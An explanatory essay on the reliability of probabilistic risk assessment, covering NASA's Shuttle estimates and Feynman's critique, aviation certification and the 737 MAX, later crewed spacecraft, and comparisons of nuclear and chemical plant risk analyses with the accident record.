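When the Shuttle first flew in April 1981, NASA assured Americans that it was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. Some of the numbers behind such claims came from studies that NASA needed because it planned to launch spacecraft carrying plutonium. According to Jones, the first study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed on about 1 launch in 40, but NASA set this record aside and "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force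 objected that the study had disregarded its own data, apparently on the sponsor's instructions, and had "no quantitative justification at all". NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis and put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

Paté-Cornell and Dillon also report that NASA's experts supplied this last figure without any formal analysis of the booster. Analysts had to accept such opinions as data, so their early studies estimated that one Shuttle would be lost in several thousand flights.

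The managers' figures were also inconsistent. The managers put the risk of losing the vehicle at 1 in 100,000 and gave the same figure for failure of its main engines, while Johnson's analysts gave that figure for the boosters. If the engines and boosters each carry that much risk, the whole vehicle must carry more, so it seems unlikely that anyone had added the figures up.

If the true risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. The record is much less useful for choosing between the other estimates, because two losses are compatible with any constant risk between about 1 in 20 and 1 in 400. The real risk also changed as NASA modified the vehicle.

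### Feynman's appendix

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he asked how managers' and engineers' estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle could differ by a factor of a thousand. The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 implied that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

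Feynman started with the record of past rocket flights, in which the range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900, or about 1 in 25. That count included the first flights of new designs, so Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. Special care with parts and inspections might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Each Shuttle had two boosters, which roughly doubled the chance of a booster failure on any flight. NASA officials argued that the record of uncrewed rockets didn't apply, because on a crewed vehicle the probability of success is "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

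As with reactors, a short run of successes can't confirm a risk as low as 1 in 100,000. But when the risk is high, there are usually warnings, because a vehicle that fails often will also come close to failing often. There were such warnings on several Shuttle flights, when hot gas eroded or leaked past the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints.

Managers took each safe return as evidence that erosion of the O-ring seals was acceptable. One seal had eroded by a third of its radius, and in a test a seal had failed only when cut three times as deep, so they claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman thought this misused the term. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack at all. The O-rings weren't supposed to erode either, and nobody understood why they eroded more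 on some flights than on others.

NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion, fitted to past measurements. Some of those measurements were twice what the model predicted and others were half, so the next flight could easily erode a seal twice as much as predicted. Feynman's main objection was that people believed the model's predictions.

Feynman used a rough calculation to set a lower limit on the risk from the Shuttle's main engines. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so that is one surprise per engine in 500 missions. The Shuttle had three engines but could survive some failures, and Feynman concluded that nobody could justify putting the risk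 from the engines below 1 in 500, even before counting the problems that engineers already knew about. The manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at the Marshall center estimated 1 in 300, and NASA's managers claimed 1 in 100,000.

This is a bound, the only kind of figure that Lewis and colleagues had allowed reactor analysts to give when they lacked data. It requires only an honest count of past problems, not a fault tree. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later calculation by Kaplan showing that the near misses before Challenger could have revealed a much higher probability of failure.

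Jones thinks a better risk estimate would have saved Challenger, at least indirectly, arguing that NASA stopped estimating risk after Apollo and therefore accepted a design with fragile heat-shield tiles, no escape system, and a crew sitting beside the rockets instead of above them. But Jones also describes a programme that had to promise cheap, frequent flights to survive politically, and managers under that pressure had already ignored one booster estimate they disliked. Engineers then warned against launching Challenger in such cold weather. Their managers could have acted on that warning without an overall probability of failure, but they overruled it.

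### What the method found after Challenger

The commission and the National Research Council, which reviewed NASA's methods after the accident, both pushed the agency towards quantitative analysis. *Space Shuttle probabilistic risk assessment* (Maggio, 1996) dates the first applications to shortly after Challenger. NASA began with two trial studies to see whether the method could find dangers that the existing lists had missed.

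One of them covered the auxiliary power units, which drive the Shuttle's hydraulic systems. Apostolakis reports that engineers had already identified 313 ways for the units to fail and had put 106 of them on the critical items list. The new analysis showed that 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the probability of losing the vehicle, and that two of them weren't on the list. The 99% figure depends on estimated frequencies and could be somewhat off. The discovery of the two missing scenarios is more robust because engineers could act on it without an exact frequency, as with the airlock at the Utah incinerator.

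The same study showed that adding backups can introduce new risks. A spare power unit protects against the breakdown of another, but it brings more hydrazine on board, a fuel that can leak and catch fire. The analysts had to weigh one risk against the other, and a rule such as "always add a spare" would have ignored the danger from the extra fuel. Together, the two trial studies also showed that parts ranked below Criticality 1 could contribute as much as 30% of the risk.

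In the early 1990s NASA commissioned a study of the tiles that protected the Shuttle's underside during re-entry. The analysts calculated that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the risk from tile failure, so inspectors knew where to look first. Only two tiles had failed in flight by then. One had a weak bond, and the other had been hit by debris, probably insulation from the external fuel tank. Different space centers managed the tank and the tiles. In 2001 Paté-Cornell and Dillon cited this link between the tank and the tiles as an example of why somebody has to analyse the vehicle from the top down.

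In February 2003 Columbia broke up on re-entry because foam insulation from the tank had punctured the front edge of its wing during launch. About ten years earlier, the tile study had identified debris from the tank as a way to lose a Shuttle, though it didn't predict this failure, since the wing's edge was made of carbon panels rather than tiles. Apostolakis wrote a few months after the accident that NASA had done "very little, if anything" with its risk numbers.

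GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996), a review by the US Congress's audit office, found that NASA still relied mainly on engineers' judgement, partly for mundane reasons. Some officials said that people distrusted quantitative analysis because they didn't understand it, and the agency had few specialists. The data were also poor. An internal study in January 1995 found important information missing from thousands of entries in one of the Shuttle databases.

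The 1995 analysis was the first to attempt a whole mission, from launch to landing. Its range of 1 in 230 to 1 in 76 is a 90% interval, according to Apostolakis, and GAO gives a median of 1 in 145. A NASA contractor produced it nine years after Challenger, when the record already included one loss in roughly 75 flights. Paté-Cornell and Dillon call the result consistent with the limited experience of the time. That agreement doesn't confirm a forecast, although people sometimes quote the analysis as proof that the method would have got the Shuttle's risk right where the managers got it wrong.

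The study's budget was also too small to cover everything, so the analysts assumed that some components added negligible risk. They left out micrometeoroids, except for hits on the tiles. In NASA's 2009 analysis, micrometeoroids and orbital debris were the largest single danger to the Shuttle, at 1 in 277 per flight, or 31% of the total risk.

Meanwhile, NASA officials lowered their estimate of the risk in steps, from 1 in 50 when flights resumed in 1988 to 1 in 254 by 1998, according to the New York Times (2005). (A chart in a later NASA paper gives 1 in 234 for 1998.) Late that year, when its estimate was at its most optimistic, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, because of a workplace safety directive. More debris then hit the Shuttle, and *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) describes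 a retrospective estimate that the risk rose by about 80%.

### The first flights in hindsight

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's most complete risk model to recalculate the Shuttle's risk at earlier points in its history. The estimated risk barely fell during the first 25 flights. It then fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents had revealed what engineers needed to fix, and ended at just over a tenth of its initial level. Benjamin and colleagues give the estimate for the first flight as 1 in 12. Pearlman (2011), citing Florida Today, gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16.

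A risk of 1 in 10 per flight is ten times higher than even the engineers had thought, but it is compatible with what happened. At that rate, NASA would lose at most one Shuttle in 25 flights about 27% of the time.

Benjamin and colleagues then asked what a careful analyst could have known at the time. They removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents, and found that a detailed analysis just before Challenger's last flight would have put the risk about five times too low. If the real risk was about 1 in 10, the analyst would have reported something like 1 in 50. That analysis would have missed most of the risk, but it would still have been some 2,000 times closer than the managers' number. However, the "real" risk also comes from a model, whose builders knew how both Shuttles had been lost.

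NASA's last major published analysis has the same problem. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues calculated a 1 in 85 risk of loss per flight and wrote that this "highly agrees" with two losses in 129 flights. Almost 200 engineers, astronauts and others had contributed to the model, and independent experts had reviewed it, but the agreement can't count as a test of the method because the analysts already knew about both losses.

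Their range is also surprisingly narrow, spanning only a factor of two. Vesely, Fragola and Stamatelatos (2002), in *From Our Readers*, had argued that such ranges often span a factor of ten or more where knowledge has gaps. They worked for NASA and one of its contractors, and they were defending the method against a critic. Like the NRC in 1979, they trusted the ranking of dangers more than the estimate of total risk. NASA eventually used the analysis mostly for comparisons of that sort. *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process* describes how NASA first used it to compare upgrades and later to support flight readiness reviews and the decision about a Hubble telescope mission.

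### Civil aviation's one in a billion

In their guidance for large airliners, American and European regulators ask manufacturers to show that each catastrophic failure condition, usually one that would cause the loss of the aircraft, has a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour.

Regulators derived the figure from experience. Earlier airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or about one per ten million hours. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. For convenience, and without an actual count, they assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions. They divided the total equally among these, which allowed each one a probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

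Civil aviation uses probability targets as design rules. Engineers sort each failure condition by how bad it would be, and the permitted probability depends on the category: about one in 100,000 flight hours for a "major" condition, one in ten million for a "hazardous" one, and one in a billion for a "catastrophic" one. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours can't meet the catastrophic target alone, so the designer adds a second, independent channel. Under the guidance, designers must also assume that any single part can fail, however reliable it seems, and make sure that the aircraft would survive. This requirement doesn't depend on a probability estimate, so it helps protect the aircraft when an estimate is too optimistic.

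No manufacturer can measure a rate of one in a billion flight hours before an aircraft enters service. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take more than 300 years to accumulate a billion hours. Manufacturers therefore show compliance using fault trees, failure rates for individual parts, and arguments that the parts fail independently. Compliance also depends on the initial sorting, which depends on what engineers expect the pilots to do.

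Misclassifying the severity of a failure contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. That classification allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time.

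The pilots faced several alarms at once, all from the same sensor fault. American accident investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing hadn't tested how crews would respond in those conditions. Boeing misjudged how bad the failure would be, so it demanded too little of the system. A more accurate failure rate for the sensor would not have corrected that mistake. The MCAS software ran as its programmers had written it, which makes this also an example of what Vesely and colleagues call a failure to function, in which every component runs but the system doesn't do its job. They note that most risk analyses model only components that stop working.

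The US Federal Aviation Administration also estimated the risk after the first crash. It expected about 15 more fatal accidents over the MAX fleet's lifetime of some 45 years if nobody fixed the software. The agency issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. An average of one accident every three years may have looked tolerable for the few months that would take. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The estimate depended on an assumption about how well pilots would cope, which the first crash had put in doubt.

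### Crewed spaceflight since the Shuttle

NASA now includes risk numbers in its requirements. It set a limit of 1 in 270 on the chance of losing a crew during a mission of about seven months for the companies that carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Before SpaceX's first crewed flight in 2020, NASA calculated the chance as 1 in 276. The calculation probably helped engineers compare dangers, with micrometeoroids and debris again among the largest. But the figure is spurious as evidence that the capsule met the limit, because the margin between 270 and 276 is about 2%, and even a thorough analysis of the early Shuttle would have been wrong by a factor of five.

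NASA faced a harder decision in 2024 with Boeing's Starliner. On its first crewed flight, the capsule leaked helium, and five of its 28 small manoeuvring thrusters stopped working as it approached the station. Engineers got four working again and tested similar thrusters on the ground. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring its two astronauts home. NASA's managers decided in August that they couldn't predict the thrusters' behaviour well enough, and sent the capsule back empty. The astronauts returned the following March in a SpaceX capsule.

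The managers had treated their inability to explain a fault as a reason not to fly, which is what Feynman had asked for. Starliner's safe landing doesn't prove that they were too cautious, just as 24 safe Shuttle flights hadn't proved that the O-rings were sound. In February 2026 NASA classed the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

The crewed Artemis II flight raised a similar question about erosion. When the uncrewed Artemis I capsule returned from the Moon in 2022, its heat shield had unexpectedly lost charred material in more than 100 places. NASA said in December 2024 that the cause was gas that had built up inside the material during re-entry and cracked it. The agency kept the same type of shield for the crewed flight and changed the re-entry path to reduce the damage. Unlike the Shuttle managers, it had a physical explanation that engineers had tested on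 the ground. Some critics, including the former astronaut Charles Camarda, still doubted that NASA understood the problem well enough. Artemis II carried four people around the Moon and back in April 2026. One safe return can rule out a very high risk, but it can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 30 from one of 1 in 300.

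## How accurate have the numbers turned out to be?

No single plant runs long enough to confirm a predicted rate of one accident in a million years, so researchers have compared different analysts' calculations for the same plant and combined the operating experience of whole fleets.

How good the numbers need to be depends on what people claim for them. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) examined what real assessments had been used for and found three claims behind those uses.

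| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The bottom-line number is accurate enough to base decisions on | False |
| The analysis improves safety measurably more than similar work without numbers | Unsupported, but not refuted |
| The analysis is of some use | Plausible, but too weak to justify the expense |

Rae and colleagues believe that a well-done analysis probably helps people design safer systems, but they searched for evidence and found very little. The critics had little evidence either. One had written that fault trees underestimate risk "often by many orders of magnitude", but when Rae and colleagues followed up the reference, they found a hypothetical remark.

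An estimate close to a limit has to be very accurate, as the imaginary plant's did, but an estimate a hundred times below the limit could be wrong by a factor of fifty and still lead to the right decision.

### Several teams, one plant

The verdict of "false" is based mainly on European benchmark exercises, in which several teams analysed the same chemical plant from the same data. According to Rae and colleagues, the teams' estimates of how likely a gas release was to kill members of the public often differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and by as much as a million.

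*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from companies, universities and government bodies analysed an ammonia storage plant between 1998 and 2001. Six of the teams estimated how often each of eleven accidental leaks would happen. For a typical leak, the highest estimate was about 150 times the lowest. For four of the eleven, it was more than 1,000 times the lowest, and the largest ratio was about 25,000.

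Much of the variation between the teams' figures came from different assumptions about how the plant worked. For one pipe, the team with the lowest figure assumed it carried ammonia for 20 hours a year, and the team with the highest assumed 8,000 hours. Some teams took different failure rates from the same reference book. The organisers then fixed the pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and asked the teams to recalculate.

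| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, first round | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch distribution pipe breaks | 7,000 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 600 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that, except for the truck's unloading arm, the remaining differences were mostly between a factor of 10 and a factor of 100. That is a little generous, since the figures they report for the bursting truck tank moved further apart. But for seven of the eleven accidents, the figures ended up within a factor of about 50 of each other.

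The first round probably exaggerates how much analysts would disagree in practice. The teams had only one site visit, and the organisers had described some of the accidents ambiguously, whereas an analyst working for the plant could ask for missing details, such as the length of a pipe. The second round is a fairer test, but the teams' estimates still differed too much to settle whether a plant just meets a limit.

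The teams also disagreed about how much harm an accident would do. If a ship's tank burst and spilled refrigerated ammonia onto the water, one team calculated that the gas would stay concentrated enough to kill 1% of people up to 185 metres away, while another calculated 3,100 metres. The teams' assumptions about how much of the ammonia would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%, and each team could cite published sources or experiments. Estimates of deaths combine both kinds of disagreement, which probably helps explain why those that Rae and colleagues describe differ more than the estimates of leaks.

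Disagreement like this can disprove a claim of accuracy even though nobody knows the true frequency. If two estimates of the same frequency differ by a factor of 10,000, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

Teams that agree on a figure may still be wrong, because they may all have made the same mistake. In the second round, three teams gave the same figure for a leak from one pipe, 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ per year. A generic rate of one failure per 10 million metre-years gives this result when multiplied by 10 metres of pipe and the share of the year the pipe was in use. The teams had probably all used that generic rate, so their agreement is no evidence that it suited this pipe.

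For the truck's unloading arm, five teams put the frequency between 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 6 × 10⁻⁶ per year, and the sixth put it at 2.1 × 10⁻³. The sixth team had considered four causes: a broken arm, a truck moving while still connected, a defective flange, and a bad connection. It found failure data only for the first and guessed the rest, and the guesses made up most of the total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic. They may be right, but the other teams' generic rates may also have left out some of those causes, and we can't tell which estimate is better by counting teams.

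A reader would not have learned any of this from the teams' error ranges. In an earlier European exercise that Lauridsen and colleagues cite, each team's stated range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. Lewis's reviewers had found the same fault in the Reactor Safety Study.

The teams agreed more closely on the rankings. All six put the bursting truck tank among the least likely accidents, and four put the ship's unloading arm first.

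These were chemical plants, and reactor analysts have better records of failures and stricter standards. Rae and colleagues also accept that a generally unreliable method can still produce a sound analysis. They point out that every industry guide they examined leaves it to expert reviewers to tell the good analyses from the bad.

### Owners against the regulator

For American reactors, the owners' estimates have been compared with the NRC's. When inspectors find a serious fault, the owner calculates how much it raised the core damage frequency, and the NRC does the same with its own model of the plant.

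Critics of the method often cite the gap between the two. Devanney, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, charts five faults for which none of the pairs agree within a factor of ten, and concludes that both sets of numbers are meaningless. The comparison comes from David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Lochbaum (2015) charted it for a general audience in *Atomic Speedometers*, but the full figures are in a table in a letter he sent to the NRC six months earlier.

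That table lists eleven faults, and for four of them the two estimates agree within a factor of ten. The closest pair differs by a factor of 2 and the median pair by about 16. The widest gap is for flood protection at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, where the NRC's estimate was about 780 times the owner's. The chart of five therefore makes the disagreement look more uniform than it was, though a median factor of 16 is still large.

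The NRC's figure was higher in all eleven cases. Lochbaum suspects that owners choose whichever inputs give the lower risk, which is plausible, since a low figure can spare them a worse rating. But the NRC's figures would tend to be higher in this sample even if nobody were biased. The sample covers only "yellow" and "red" findings, the two most serious of four grades, and the NRC's own risk estimate helps determine the grade. A fault that the owner rated as riskier than the NRC did would rarely appear in the table.

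Lochbaum (2017), in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, also argued that the gap had barely narrowed in decades, but it narrowed roughly sixfold if Three Mile Island is excluded. The industry's estimates averaged 11.8% of the NRC's for the ten most serious events in a comparison covering 1969 to 1979, and 12.7% for ten findings since 2000. The earlier average includes Three Mile Island, where both sides put the chance of core damage at 100% because it had happened. For each of the other nine events, the industry's figure was below 7% of the NRC's, and the average was about 2%.

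A disagreement this large can decide whether a plant meets a rule. For example, the NRC's July 2026 proposal on plant changes includes a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year. For Watts Bar's flood fault, the owner's estimate of the increase in risk was about one-sixtieth of that limit, and the NRC's was 13 times the limit. The comparison is only an illustration, because the fault was an accident of maintenance or design, not a planned change.

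### The accident record

Reactors have now run long enough in total to test some estimates. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight commercial reactors whose fuel had partly melted in 15,247 reactor-years of operation up to the end of 2012. These were two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three at Fukushima (2011). The rate was about one per 1,900 reactor-years.

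The companies hoping to sell reactors to India were quoting much lower rates. Areva gave a core damage frequency of 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year for its EPR, and Westinghouse gave 5.09 × 10⁻⁷ for its AP1000. Indian officials quoted 10⁻⁷ for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam.

Raju asked how probable it was, given the record, that the true rate was that low. If accidents are independent and happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of exactly n accidents in T reactor-years is (λT)ⁿe^(−λT)/n!, the Poisson formula. Raju treated all rates as equally plausible beforehand and updated on the record. When λT is small, the probability that the true rate is λ or lower is then roughly (λT)ⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)!. At Westinghouse's rate, the expected number of accidents worldwide, λT, is 0.0078. With eight accidents on record, the probability that the true rate is that low or lower is about 3 × 10⁻²⁵.

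The main objection is that none of the eight reactors was an EPR or an AP1000. Those designs have different safety systems, and their designers had studied the earlier accidents, so the poor record of older reactors doesn't refute a claim about the new ones.

Raju replied with a second calculation, in which reactors became steadily safer as the industry gained experience. The probability that the current accident rate is as low as Westinghouse's figure rose to about 10⁻¹⁷, still negligible. But Raju had also assumed that reactors became at most 50 times safer over the whole period. With eight accidents and the full fiftyfold improvement, the best-fitting rate at the end of 2012 is about one accident in 24,000 reactor-years, whereas Westinghouse claimed one in 2 million. The assumption itself therefore rules out most of the improvement the company claimed. The model also represents the average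 of the reactors running in 2012, many of them decades old, so it couldn't detect a jump in safety that came with a new design.

Raju's analysis doesn't refute the vendors' figures, but the record doesn't support them either. Raju makes a similar point about India, where officials cited hundreds of reactor-years without a major accident as proof of safety. Even if the true rate were one accident in 1,000 reactor-years, India would have had about a two in three chance of having none in its 394 reactor-years.

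Raju also argues that the vendors don't believe their own figures. Indian law capped compensation for an accident at about 25 billion rupees. At the accident rate quoted for Kudankulam, insuring a reactor for that sum should cost around 2,500 rupees a year, yet suppliers refused to accept liability. Their refusal suggests that they doubted the figures, but they might also have feared lawsuits or, as Raju mentions, a future government that ignored the cap.

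Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries of its 787 would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but they did so twice in 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two such events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. However, aircraft makers produce many such estimates, and the public mostly hears about the ones that fail.

A fairer test of the reactor analyses is to compare the record with the rates analysts gave for the kinds of plants that were running. One accident per 10,000 reactor-years is a convenient figure because it is the NRC's benchmark for core damage and about the average that American owners calculated in the 1990s. At that rate, 15,247 reactor-years should produce about 1.5 accidents.

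| Accidents counted | Number | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| All eight on Raju's list | 8 | 2 in 10,000 |
| The same list, with Fukushima counted once | 6 | 1 in 200 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 50 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima counted once | 3 | 1 in 5 |

In the top row, the record is strong evidence against a rate of one in 10,000, but in the bottom row it is hardly any evidence.

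Raju says it is incorrect to count Fukushima as one accident, because three reactors melted and all three contributed operating time to the total. Counting three is right for calculating how many reactors melt per reactor-year. But the Poisson formula assumes that accidents are independent, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so counting them separately makes the record look more surprising than it was. Whether smaller accidents count depends on the definition of core damage. The first accident at Saint-Laurent melted 50 kilograms of fuel, which some definitions include, but it was far less severe than Chernobyl.

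Other researchers have counted the accidents differently. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) compares several published counts, ranging from three accidents to eleven, which give rates for all the world's power reactors from about one accident in 5,000 reactor-years to one in 1,250. This disagreement is narrower than the one between the ammonia teams, but it means that the record doesn't provide a single agreed figure to check the analyses against.

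The Reactor Safety Study estimated one meltdown in 17,000 reactor-years. Siu and colleagues counted one core-damage accident at American plants, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the study's estimate was right, the chance of at least one such accident in that time was about 1 in 5. If the true rate was ten times higher, the chance of no more than one was about 1 in 3. Neither result would be surprising, so the American record is too short to show whether the estimate was good or ten times too low.

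### The regulator's reply

Siu and colleagues wrote their report for the NRC in response to criticism after Fukushima. George Apostolakis, by then an NRC commissioner, started the project in 2013. They object to accident counts mainly because the arithmetic treats all reactors as identical and unchanging. Recent estimates for American boiling-water reactors alone differ by a factor of about 20 between plants, and owners have made many safety improvements since Three Mile Island.

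This is a good reason not to regulate a plant in Ohio by the world average, but a weaker defence of the plant's own estimate, because the analysts calculated some of those differences and improvements. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between the record and the analyses should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods. They also say the results are uncertain by "orders of magnitude" and warn readers to remember this when they see several significant digits. The estimates they list for new designs range from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, compared with a median of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ for operating American plants.

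Siu and colleagues also say that a risk analysis doesn't predict the future. An analyst who calls a 7 the most likely roll of two dice isn't wrong when a 2 comes up. That is fair for one accident, but an estimated frequency does imply roughly how many accidents to expect over many reactor-years. They calculate that the chance of a core-damage accident somewhere in the United States is about 5% per decade if nothing changes. Several accidents in a decade would be strong evidence against that figure, though a decade without one would barely test it.

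The estimates match operating experience better for individual parts. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates observed in operation generally matched those in the analyses, as did the rates for four of the five types of safety system compared; the fifth had too few data. Rae and colleagues don't accept this as independent evidence of accuracy, because analysts feed the counted failures back into their models. The agreement also doesn't show whether the analysts combined the parts correctly or missed a way for them to fail together.

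### Is the analysis worth doing anyway?

Years before he became a commissioner, Apostolakis was already defending risk analysis on grounds other than its bottom-line number, as the airlock at the Utah incinerator illustrates. On this view, trying to quantify a plant's risks is valuable because it forces engineers to rank different dangers on one scale, combine knowledge from different fields and notice where they know too little. Large differences between the totals needn't matter. Rae and colleagues even suggest that several analyses of the same plant, by people with different backgrounds, might be a cheap way to learn about it.

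Around 1990, a French study found that the core damage frequency during low-power operation and shutdown could, in some conditions, be comparable to that at full power. In response, the NRC had two American plants analysed, and regulators now routinely consider the risk during those periods.

However, examples can't show that the numbers were necessary. A competent team might have noticed the danger of a shut-down plant by reviewing its operating procedures, and nobody knows what such a review would have found for the same money. The quantified study of the Shuttle's power units comes closer to a comparison, because it found two important scenarios missing from NASA's older list. But it was also a second review, which often finds something the first one missed.

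The falling risk estimates also can't settle whether risk analysis made plants safer, because they are themselves products of risk analysis. For a fleet of 100 American reactors, estimates from the mid-1990s implied about one core-damage accident a century, and later ones implied half that rate. Siu and colleagues attribute the fall partly to real improvements and partly to changes in the models.

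The ammonia exercise also happened to test whether using numbers changes priorities, because the seventh team didn't estimate probabilities. It counted how many independent failures would have to coincide to cause each accident, and its ranking was close to the reverse of the others'. It put the bursting truck tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's unloading arm among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues object that counting barriers is not enough without judging how good each one is. That seems right, since one thick steel wall can be more reliable than three bad valves. But only one team used this method, and nobody had a record of real accidents at the plant to show whose priorities were better.

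A proper test would give comparable teams the same plant, budget and time, and let only half of them use probabilities. Rae and colleagues point to one possible measure, the number of distinct chains of causes each team finds. That would test how well the teams find these chains but not how well they rank them, and ranking is where numbers are supposed to help most. So the teams should also choose a few repairs they could afford. Researchers could then check, over years of operation at many plants, which choices would have prevented more of the faults and near misses that occurred. With enough teams, researchers could separate the effect of the method from the teams' skill.

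The comparison should also include cost. If a quantified analysis takes several times as long as an unquantified one and finds slightly more, it can make a plant less safe by using up money that would have paid for inspections or repairs. Rae and colleagues therefore think it isn't enough to show that the method has some use.

Devanney has proposed a test, offering to bet $10,000 at even odds that the next significant release of radioactivity from a nuclear plant will follow a chain of events missing from that plant's event tree. A win for Devanney would be further evidence that analysts' lists of possible accidents are incomplete. But an analysis that missed that accident could still have led engineers to prevent several others.

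## Why do analyses of new systems produce numbers with too little behind them?

A risk analysis produces a number whether its inputs come from decades of records or from guesses, because the arithmetic is the same. Five problems can leave that number with little support, and an analysis of a new system is exposed to all of them.

They all appear in a catalogue of 78 flaws that Rae and colleagues compiled from published criticism, peer reviews of real assessments and their own industrial experience. The catalogue grades an analysis by its worst flaws:

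- **Unrepeatable:** the report leaves out so much that nobody can tell how the analysts reached the result.
- **Invalid:** mistakes in the analysis outweigh the uncertainty it was supposed to measure.
- **Valid but inaccurate:** mistakes distort the result but probably don't dominate it.
- **Accurate but challengeable:** competent people still disagree, and current science can't settle who is right.

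### Failures that nobody listed

The analyst adds up the risks of the accidents on a list, so an accident missing from the list adds nothing to the total. By itself, this error can only make the estimate too low.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety* (Wortman and Kee, 2022) describes an example from the South Texas nuclear plant. In December 1995 an electrical fault shut down a reactor running at full power, and three of its 57 control rods stopped a few inches short of the bottom of the core. The fuel was a new design, and radiation had made it prone to buckling. Staff had tested the rods after refuelling, but the test timed each rod only until it began to brake, and these rods stuck after that point. The electrical fault, which came from a wire pinched during maintenance, was also unexpected. Analysts could not have entered a probability for a kind of failure they didn't know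 about. The reactor stayed safely shut down because its designers had given the rods more stopping power than they needed.

Wortman and Kee argue that an analyst can only calculate the probability of failure given what engineers know at the time. This equals the probability given all the relevant facts only if nothing important remains undiscovered, and nobody can tell whether that is true. Omissions make the total too low, but other errors can raise it, so Wortman and Kee go too far in concluding that quantitative analysis always gives optimistic results.

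Lewis and colleagues accepted in 1978 that no list of reactor accidents could be complete, and asked whether the missing accidents could double the total risk or worse. Some of them thought the missing accidents could add at most a small multiple. They reasoned that American reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years, and that the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for a meltdown was below the upper limit set by that experience by less than a factor of 100. If the unlisted accidents were much more likely than the listed ones, early signs of them should already have appeared. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. The first group's argument is reasonable, but it depends on operating experience, and a new system has very little.

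A few researchers have checked hazard lists against later events. Suokas and Pyy, in a study cited by Rae and colleagues, compared the lists for several chemical plants with the plants' accidents and incidents over the following years and found significant gaps in the lists. The lists covered physical failures best and management and design problems worst.

Analysts also leave out whole categories of causes, such as software or human error. Rae and colleagues don't think this invalidates an analysis if the analysts state the omission clearly, but readers can easily mistake the risk from the causes studied for the risk from all causes. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) objected that analysts studying American nuclear plants assumed that reactor pressure vessels cannot fail, even though brittle metal had forced the Yankee Rowe plant to shut down. The safety system arguably worked there,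 since the plant closed before its vessel broke, but the shutdown doesn't justify assigning vessel failure a probability of zero.

### Safeguards treated as independent

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju supposes that each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, which is pessimistic, and that the failures are independent. The chance that exactly 12 fail in the same year is then 13 × 0.1¹² × 0.9, or about 10⁻¹¹. That is once in 85 billion years, roughly six times the age of the universe.

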